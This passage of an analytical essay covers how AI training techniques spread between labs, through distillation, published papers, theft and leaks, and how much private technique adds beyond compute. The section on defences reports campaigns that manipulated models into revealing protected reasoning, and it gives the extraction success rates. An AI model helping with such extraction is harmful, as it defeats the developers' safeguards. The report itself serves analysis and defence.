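where x is the text so far, v runs over all possible next tokens, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Someone who pays for access to a closed model usually sees only the text it writes. They can still train a student to predict that text, and most people now call this distillation as well.

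DeepSeek's R1 shows how well this can work. DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the resulting models on two sets of competition math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
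| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's own report says it trained them on written examples, which is all that a customer of a closed model would have.)

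*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the big American labs' industry body, says distillation transfers capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That fairly describes the 32-billion-parameter student's result on MATH, but not the result of the smallest student, which scored nearly two thirds lower than its teacher on AIME.

The student model acquires the ability because each example shows what a strong model writes at every step of a solution. The student's developers learn very little about how the teacher came to write that way. In R1's case, they could have copied the reasoning without learning which rules scored the answers, the order of the training stages, or why DeepSeek gave up on tree search. To improve on the teacher, they would need their own training method. Epoch AI, following Nathan Lambert, thinks that reasoning well on a wide range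 of tasks typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

Distillation therefore mostly helps developers catch up. Epoch AI guesses that it can give a lab several times as much capability per unit of compute, but probably not ten times. The evidence is patchy. Distillation appears to save several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute on MATH, but much less on GPQA. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks.

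A strong model can also do part of a lab's research work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, with about 150,000 exchanges, had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A lab can thus start collecting data from a new model almost at once, although it still has to train its own model on that data.

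Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it uses these distillation campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives distillation a smaller role, calling it "likely only a partial factor" because Chinese labs publish genuine innovations that American AI leaders recognise. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urged policymakers to ask how much distillation really contributes before they restrict models.

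### Defences against distillation

In 2026 the American labs worked hard to prevent distillation, in which one lab trains a model on the outputs of another lab's model. They focused on protecting the hidden reasoning that a model produces before its answer, because it makes better training material. OpenAI tested this and found that models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than models trained on summaries of it, and kept an advantage after further reinforcement learning, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

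OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes a campaign dating back to early July in which attackers manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

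The labs report large improvements since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described combining model training, filters, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

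Attackers can try again after a failure, and OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Suppose each successful attempt yields one training example, and a distiller wants 800,000 of them, as many as DeepSeek used for its student models. That takes about 3.5 million attempts at a success rate of 22.9%, and about 89 million at 0.9%. The new safeguards would therefore require about 25 times as many attempts, which may be enough to stop many campaigns but not a very well-funded one. Anyone who can get an account can also still collect ordinary answers and train a student model on them.

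Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about these attacks. They cooperate on this because each benefits when the others' models are harder to copy. If the defences work, followers will find it harder to catch up. The leaders' progress should hardly change, since they rely much less on copying one another's outputs.

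### Papers from universities and open labs

Closed labs can read everything that other people publish. A good paper explains the method and the reasons for it, and often includes the code, so it passes on much more than a rumour or a product does. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method it used for R1 and an attention mechanism that reduces the memory a model needs. Brookings also points to Moonshot's way of training models to run with very low-precision numbers, which makes the models cheaper to use. Any American lab can adopt these ideas without giving anything in return.

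Open tools and datasets also help techniques spread, even when nobody releases the leading model. Rethink Priorities used the term "diffusion cascade" to describe how published software, smaller models and partial descriptions of methods made it easier for other developers to build something like GPT-3.

A paper doesn't usually establish that a technique works at the scale of a frontier model, because few people outside the leading labs can afford to check. A closed lab has to run its own trials before it risks a large training run on the idea. The richest labs may still gain more from a paper than the people who wrote it, because some innovations, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute as models grow, according to Epoch AI.

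This channel weakens the case that secrecy holds back the leaders, since they can already use the open labs' discoveries and miss only what other closed labs know. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that was nearly everything important, and called academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to frontier progress. DeepSeek's later work shows that he overstated this, at least if one counts open companies as well as universities.

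### Theft and the labs' security

Theft can transfer things that conversation cannot, such as complete source code or a model's weights. In the best-documented case, a Google engineer named Linwei Ding copied material from source files into Apple Notes on a company laptop in 2022 and 2023, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time, and Ding came under suspicion only after starting to promote new companies in China.

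Stolen weights, like distillation, provide a model without the method for making its successor. Aschenbrenner thought that GPT-4's weights alone would do little for China, but that stolen techniques could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. Theft matters mainly for developers beyond the reach of American courts, because a big American lab that used a competitor's stolen code would be taking a serious legal risk.

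In 2024, Aschenbrenner described security at AI labs as barely better than a random start-up's. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or separation between projects. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, rated itself at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner was arguing for security run with government help, and some of his evidence is second-hand. For example, friends told him that ByteDance had emailed almost everyone on the Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

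Labs have since become more careful about what they disclose. DeepMind vets papers more strictly, Anthropic redacts outside evaluations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI guard their models' reasoning. They seem to have done less to keep secrets from their own staff. Shlegeris says there is some compartmentalisation, but thinks a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows but a well-connected outsider doesn't. He was still hearing apparent leaks in 2026. It is much harder to judge whether the labs could now stop a foreign intelligence service, because successful spying can go undetected.

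Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would build a technical lead equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute if they kept their secrets, and that they would otherwise leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. Leaks could explain the small gap, but so could distillation, published research and Chinese labs' own discoveries. The American secrets may also have been less valuable than Aschenbrenner thought.

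Labs could tighten their security. Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though some employees could give away a firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. He thinks only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough. If labs did tighten security, techniques would spread more slowly.

### How long is the diffusion lag?

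The available figures measure quite different things:

| Case | What the figure measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Gopher | From publication to a better model at another lab | 7 months |
| GPT-3 and OPT-175B | From publication to a deliberate replication | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold | From DeepMind's results to a weaker academic version | 7 months |
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | From announcement to an open model of the same kind | 4 months |
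| Shlegeris's estimate | What inside information is worth to a safety researcher | 2.5 months |

Shlegeris's figure, the most recent, comes from a thought experiment. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier AI company, with access to all its private information, and a crystal ball showing him everything he would otherwise know some months in the future. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball looked about 2.5 months ahead. AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

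This is a personal judgement about information that helps make AI go well, including how companies train models to be safe, how far their managers can be trusted and what unreleased models can do. Shlegeris ranks architecture and algorithms as historically the least important of these areas. A competitor's engineers would rank them much higher and would care about details of data and settings that make no difference to safety. They also have to get a technique working in their own system, which takes longer than hearing about it. But they can do more with a hint than an outsider can. The figure is some evidence that big secrets don't stay secret for years, but it doesn't measure how fast training techniques spread.

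The lag between two labs is the time the rival takes to learn of a technique, rebuild it and train a model with it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for at least ten months. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made companies release models soon after training and testing them. Rebuilding a technique has taken up to several months, though Anthropic is rumoured to have built its version of o1's reasoning in two weeks. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes three months.

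If a lab now releases a model a month or two after finishing it, these figures suggest that a technique requiring fresh pretraining takes roughly five to nine months to spread. A technique that a rival can add to an existing model might spread in half that time. These estimates are crude, and the delay before release could grow again. Shlegeris expects that a company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its models, and that gossip might stop as well.

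It also applies only to techniques whose effects outsiders can see. Outsiders noticed when o1 began to solve hard mathematics problems. A better optimiser or data-filtering method may show up only as a slightly better or cheaper model, and competitors would not know where the gain came from. Such a technique could stay inside one lab until somebody who knows it changes jobs or another lab finds it independently.

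## How much of a model's performance comes from private technique

Sharing can help the best models improve faster only if each leading lab lacks useful techniques that another has. If the labs' models differ mainly because of how much compute each lab can buy, publishing everything would do little to improve the best models.

Outsiders can't inspect labs' private techniques, but they can compare models trained with the same amount of compute. If one model scores higher, something other than compute caused the difference.

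### A comparison of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. They calculated training compute C from each model's parameters and training tokens, and fitted this equation:

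ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. Percentages flatten out as they approach 100, whereas log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On the right side:

- β₀ is a constant that sets the starting level.
- β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
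- δ is the period effect. It measures how much better models were than those released before October 2023, for the same compute. Mertens and colleagues call this shared progress.
- ν is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". It measures how much better one company's models were than those of small developers, for the same compute and period.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

An effect of a given size can also be expressed as an amount of compute. A period effect δ, for example, is worth a factor of

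M = 10^(δ/β)

Mertens and colleagues found that β was 0.79 and that shared progress accounted for a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. Developer effects ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Nvidia, and Microsoft's was 60.5-fold. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

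At the frontier, growth in compute was much larger than any of these factors. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The study breaks down the improvement as follows (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding):

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
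| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. The individual effect is negative because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Mertens and colleagues say that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That percentage depends on how small the baseline model is, so the breakdown in the table is more informative.

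The leading closed labs also look similar to one another. The study's coefficients imply that Google was about 6 times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic 9 times, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times, so the largest gap among the four is about twofold. But these estimates are very imprecise, and those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are consistent with no advantage over small developers.

### Converting efficiency into months

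Suppose a lab learns a technique that makes its training three times as efficient. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48, so with β at 0.79 the log-odds rise by 0.38. A model that would have scored 50% now scores about 59%.

The same technique looks less impressive near the top of a test's scale, where a model that would have scored 85% without it rises only to 89%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores with a ceiling eventually converge, even if one developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than another's. Measures without a ceiling, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, may not converge. Two labs with nearly equal test scores can therefore have quite different techniques.

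Time is a more useful unit. If frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a technique worth a factor of M is worth

months = 12 × ln(M) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold gain is worth about eight months. Slower rates are also plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, which will eventually limit how fast training runs can grow.

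The table applies these rates to gains of different sizes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and once in a while 10-fold.

| Efficiency gain | Months, if compute grows 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
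| 2× | 5.2 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| 3× | 8.2 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| 10× | 17.2 | 19.9 | 30.2 |

These are months of growth in compute alone. Labs improve their techniques at the same time, so a gain is worth fewer months of overall progress. If compute grows 5-fold a year and better techniques multiply that by 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a threefold gain is worth about five months. A lab that receives a new technique also moves ahead only once, and doesn't keep progressing faster unless more techniques follow.

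### How far to trust the study

The developer effects that Mertens and colleagues measure include better data, engineering skill and the use of teacher models, as well as secret methods. Microsoft, with one of the largest effects, is known for its small Phi models, which it trained heavily on text written by larger models. The study counts the compute that went into the small model but not into its teacher. Much of the 60-fold advantage may therefore come from the teacher's compute, which wouldn't help a lab trying to build the best model in the world.

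Compute figures for the closed models are outsiders' estimates. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would still account for most of the improvement, at about 2.2 points of log-odds instead of 2.9.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the estimated closed models. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute was still the largest factor in the improvement since Llama 2. But they seem to have overstated V3's compute. Their figure of 10^25.8 operations matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of its parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting 37 billion gives a figure about 18 times lower, or roughly four times the compute of Llama 2.

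This correction reverses the result for V3. With the same β, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds, and better techniques and data must explain most of the rest. The estimated 2.3-fold developer effect for DeepSeek is probably too low for the same reason. V3 is evidence that technique matters, but DeepSeek described the model's methods in a public report, so V3 isn't evidence that secret technique matters.

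The results also depend on which models are included. In the study's regression on the 61 largest models from major developers, β is only 0.47. The coefficients imply about 50-fold shared progress instead of 7.5-fold, and a gap between xAI and Google of more than sixfold instead of twofold. It seems safe to conclude that compute was very important at the frontier, but I would not rely on any one figure for the labs' private advantages.

 

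Labs with similar efficiency may still have a lot to teach each other, and even a precise estimate of each lab's efficiency wouldn't show how much. Suppose two labs each have five private techniques, with none in common, and each technique improves efficiency 1.2-fold. The labs would look equally efficient in the regression, yet each could gain up to 2.5-fold by learning the other's techniques.

The period effect is just as hard to interpret, because it includes any average gain across developers. A technique counts as shared progress whether one lab published it, employees leaked it, or every lab discovered it separately. The 7.5-fold gain therefore comes partly from the duplicated research that critics of secrecy complain about.

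### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on how much compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

This omission matters more now than it did in early 2025. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training and from more compute for reinforcement learning, but it first needed a method that could make good use of that compute.

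In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't speed up similarly until late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have gotten the same gain from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later.

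If so, a technique made a large difference at the frontier, and a second leading lab took a long time to get its full benefit. This is compatible with the rumour that Anthropic rebuilt o1's method within weeks, since a lab can copy the basic method quickly and still need many months to build enough training tasks and learn to run it at scale. But the data are sparse, and both explanations could be partly right.

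### Where past efficiency gains came from

Another way to study technique is to rebuild old models and change one part at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers with different optimisers, activation functions and other components, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

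Most changes produced less than a 2-fold gain. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, produced a 7.9-fold gain at this small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains. Techniques from different labs might overlap in the same way, so a lab that adopted all its rivals' methods would probably gain less than the product of their separate gains.

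The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small models and estimated that the transformer was 77 times as efficient at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 times as efficient at those of 2023. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and training text added another factor of 3.7. Together, these two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain the researchers reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale.

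Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. So the largest known gains of that period reached everyone through papers, even if OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla rule. This suggests that publishing a major discovery can help the whole field. It is much weaker evidence of how valuable today's secrets are, because outsiders can only test disclosed techniques. Private methods could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between the estimates of 3,360 and 22,000, but so could better data or errors in either estimate.

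The extrapolation is also long. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of its curve becomes a large one at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the transformer a smaller advantage of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online debate, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. Many of the others appear in published reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models.

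If the value of a technique depends on scale, the most useful secret may be which techniques still work in large models. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Data may be another valuable secret. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined public model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At small scale, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Labs disclose very little about their data, so secrecy may cover the part of pretraining where the gains are largest. The gains from data could be smaller at the frontier, because large models need so much text that strict filtering can do more harm than good.

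### Why catch-up estimates say little about the frontier

Published estimates of progress in technique range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed the evidence and guessed that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) measured prices instead, and found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

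| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public recipes and data in small models | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Amodei's guess | Gains in technique as of 2025 | 4× |
| Epoch AI | Compute needed for a given capability | 10× |
| Roodman | Price of a given level of performance | 13× |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an earlier level | 16× to 60× |

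The 60-fold annual gain that MIRI measured is catch-up progress, so it doesn't show that technique matters more than compute at the frontier, even though it is far larger than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's outputs. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute, but this method required BERT to exist first and would not have produced a better model than BERT.

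Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Yet they attributed most of the improvement in the best models to compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly distinguishes between doing familiar tasks with less compute and doing tasks that no model could do before. In its model of AI research, neither can fully substitute for the other.

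Labs can measure their own frontier progress more directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match a new model. If the new model took 3 × 10^25 operations and the old methods would have needed 10^26, the gain is a little over threefold. Davidson has heard rumours of 10-fold gains a year and thinks labs probably calculate them this way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions even Amodei's fourfold figure and suggests that it may count some improvements twice. If a lab buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as an efficiency gain even though efficiency has only returned to its earlier level.

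Even an accurate figure of this kind would combine a lab's own discoveries with those it borrowed. Measuring the private share would require comparing two labs' methods at the same compute. The nearest public example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, about a month after xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If those estimates are right, and the difference came from technique, OpenAI's advantage over xAI was worth about a year of compute growth. But Mertens and colleagues, using models from only a few months earlier, had estimated that xAI was slightly more efficient than OpenAI.

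## How seeing rivals' work changes the search for improvements

Sharing would affect which ideas the labs try, as well as how often they repeat one another's work. A researcher who can see the best existing method can improve it, instead of improving a worse one or starting from nothing. But if all researchers can see the best method, they may all work on it and neglect an alternative that looks worse at first but would have turned out better.

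Researchers have studied both effects in programming contests, laboratory games and simulations. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI labs, so it is unclear how much of the evidence applies to them.

### A model of refinements and fresh starts

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected about 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks. Each attempt had a score, so they could identify the ones that beat all earlier attempts.

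| Field | Source | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | Reaxys | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | Protein Data Bank | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| Artificial intelligence | Papers with Code | 385 | 10,439 |
| Computational biomedicine | DREAM Challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Data science | Kaggle | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| Data science | TopCoder | 414 | 188,807 |
| Theoretical computer science | MATLAB contests | 19 | 45,914 |
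| Motor racing | Formula 1 | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel building | Laboratory experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Three patterns appeared in all nine datasets. Records came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would have if people had been guessing at random.

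With random guessing, the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the number of records after n attempts grows like ln n. That is about 7 for 1,000 attempts and 9 for 10,000. To explain why real records come faster, Yin and Wang built a simple model:

- A solution has many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. The overall score is a weighted sum of these.
- With probability p, an attempt is a fresh start, which draws new random scores for every component.
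- Otherwise the attempt is a refinement. It takes the best solution so far and redraws one component, leaving the rest alone.
- When a refinement succeeds, the search moves to another component. When it fails, the next refinement tries the same component again.

The model produces bursts because a component that nobody has worked on yet is easy to improve. After n attempts, the number of records S grows roughly as

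S(n) ~ (1 − p) × n/ln n + p × ln n

The n/ln n term comes from refinements and the ln n term from fresh starts. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first by 7.5 but raises the second by only a third, so nearly all the records in a long search are refinements.

In the model, openness should make new records come faster because more attempts refine the best solution so far. If people can't see that solution, most of them have to refine something worse or start afresh and hope to beat it.

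The model also predicts that secrecy favours whoever is ahead. In a closed contest, the record holder's chance of setting the next record should fall slowly, in proportion to 1/ln n, while everyone else's falls in proportion to 1/n. Yin and Wang found roughly this in data-science contests, where record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate and the other entrants' rate dropped about as steeply as predicted.

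### Open and closed phases of programming contests

Yin and Wang tested the effect of disclosure using the 19 MATLAB contests, in which people wrote programs for problems too hard to solve exactly in a reasonable time. In the early contests, entrants could see every program as soon as it was submitted. Later contests hid the programs for the first two days and then opened them to everyone. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length.

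Yin and Wang made this comparison in two ways, and each has a weakness. They first compared the hidden days of the later contests with the same days of the earlier ones, but those contests had different problems and probably different entrants. They also compared the two phases of the same contest, but the open phase always came second and revealed two days of hidden work at once, which could cause a brief burst of records. Still, records usually become rarer as a contest goes on, and here they came faster just when the programs became visible, which suggests that seeing the programs helped.

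The 2.3 figure counts records and doesn't measure how much the programs improved. In an open contest, someone can change one setting in the leading program and take the lead by a tiny margin. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of such contests and reports 16 successful tweaks of the current best entry for every successful leap to something new. The results of leaps varied far more than those of tweaks. Most novel solutions failed, according to the University of St Andrews' *No pain, no gain*, but a few produced large advances.

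Suppose a closed phase produces ten records that each add one point to the best score, and an open phase of the same length produces 23 that each add 0.4 points. The closed phase gains 10 points and the open phase gains 9.2, even though the open phase has 2.3 times as many records. With these record counts, openness speeds up progress only if the average record in the open phase adds more than about 43% as much as the average record in the closed phase.

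The model also leaves out the main danger of sharing, which is that everyone refines the current best solution and gets stuck. This can't happen in the model because the overall score is a weighted sum, so improving one component never makes another worse. In real designs the parts interact, so a lab may have to change several at once, and accept worse results for a while, to reach a better design.

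Yin and Wang apply their argument to AI, where they expect open ecosystems to accumulate advances faster and closed ones to depend more on rare leaps. They didn't test this. They used their AI data, which came from a site that tracked results on public benchmarks, only to look for the three general patterns.

### An experiment with early disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, also measured the quality of the results. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes, using a problem from Harvard Medical School. Entrants wrote programs to identify the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and an automatic test scored each program for accuracy and speed.

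Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided 733 people into three groups with similar skills. In the first group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. In the second, everyone could see every submission immediately. The third group worked in secret for a week and then saw everything. Each group had the same prize money, $1,000 a week, but in the second group half of it went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used.

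| | Code hidden throughout | Hidden for one week | Code always visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group with visible code got a much better result with much less work. In a survey that about 60% of people answered, its active members reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14.1 hours in the hidden group. If those who didn't answer worked similar hours, the visible group spent about 330 hours in total and the hidden group about 650.

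There are several possible reasons for the lower effort. Credit for earlier work was harder to protect, which could also affect how much research companies pay for. Reading a rival's code can replace some testing. Some people may also have seen the leading entries and decided they couldn't win.

In the group that could see each other's code, 30 of the 33 people who submitted something had looked at other people's submissions, and those 30 opened an average of 34 each. Scores in this group tended to rise together and stay close to the best so far, while scores in the group whose code was hidden were scattered at every stage of the contest.

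Three experts identified which of ten basic techniques each program used, and Boudreau and Lakhani counted each combination of techniques as an approach. The visible group tried 30% fewer approaches than the hidden group. That alone is weak evidence of crowding, because the visible group also made less than a third as many submissions. It tried a new approach about once every five submissions, compared with once every twelve in the hidden group.

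The spread of submissions across approaches is better evidence. In this contest, the visible group concentrated more on a few approaches, and they were good ones. When Boudreau and Lakhani ranked all the approaches by the best score anyone achieved with each, every submission from the visible group used one from the top half.

The difference between the best scores matters most for frontier progress, since the typical entrant did no better with visible code. But each rule was tested on only one group, so one exceptionally good programmer could account for much of the gap between 71 and 100. The third group's best score fell in between, which is reassuring but isn't a repeat of the experiment. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that early disclosure generally leads to better results. They expect it to work best where people already know a good approach, and disclosure at the end to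 work better where the problem needs wide experimentation.

Members of the hidden group could see everyone's scores and rankings throughout, just as today's closed labs can see their rivals' benchmark results but not how those rivals got them.

### How early sharing can settle on the wrong method

Sharing can also lead a whole group to abandon a better method. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, A to D. They know how well an old treatment works but are unsure whether a new one is better. Each uses the treatment they think is more likely to be better. Only tests of the new treatment can settle the question, because using the old one provides no information about the new one.

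Suppose the new treatment is better, but a test has a 40% chance of making it look worse. C and D both start out favouring it, so they each test it, and both get a bad result. This happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A bad result is more likely if the treatment is worse (60%) than if it is better (40%), so each one multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
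|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If C and D share their results, all four researchers' confidence in the new treatment drops below 50%. Nobody tests it again, and the group stays with the second-best method permanently. If C and D keep their results to themselves, D's confidence stays at 56% and D runs another test, which has a 60% chance of a good result.

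The example can be carried further by assuming that every later test has the same odds. With full sharing, the group gives up as soon as it has seen two more bad results than good ones. The chance that this never happens is

1 − (0.4/0.6)² = 5/9, or about 56%

Without sharing, D gives up at the same point, but only D's own results count. C gives up after a single bad result more than the good ones, and so has a one in three chance of never stopping. The chance that at least one of them keeps going, and eventually gathers enough evidence to convince the others, is

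1 − (4/9 × 2/3) = 19/27, or about 70%

So working separately makes the group more likely to find the better treatment, though it takes longer. Zollman found the same trade-off in simulations of larger groups. Among all the possible networks of six researchers, the five that reached the right answer fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two.

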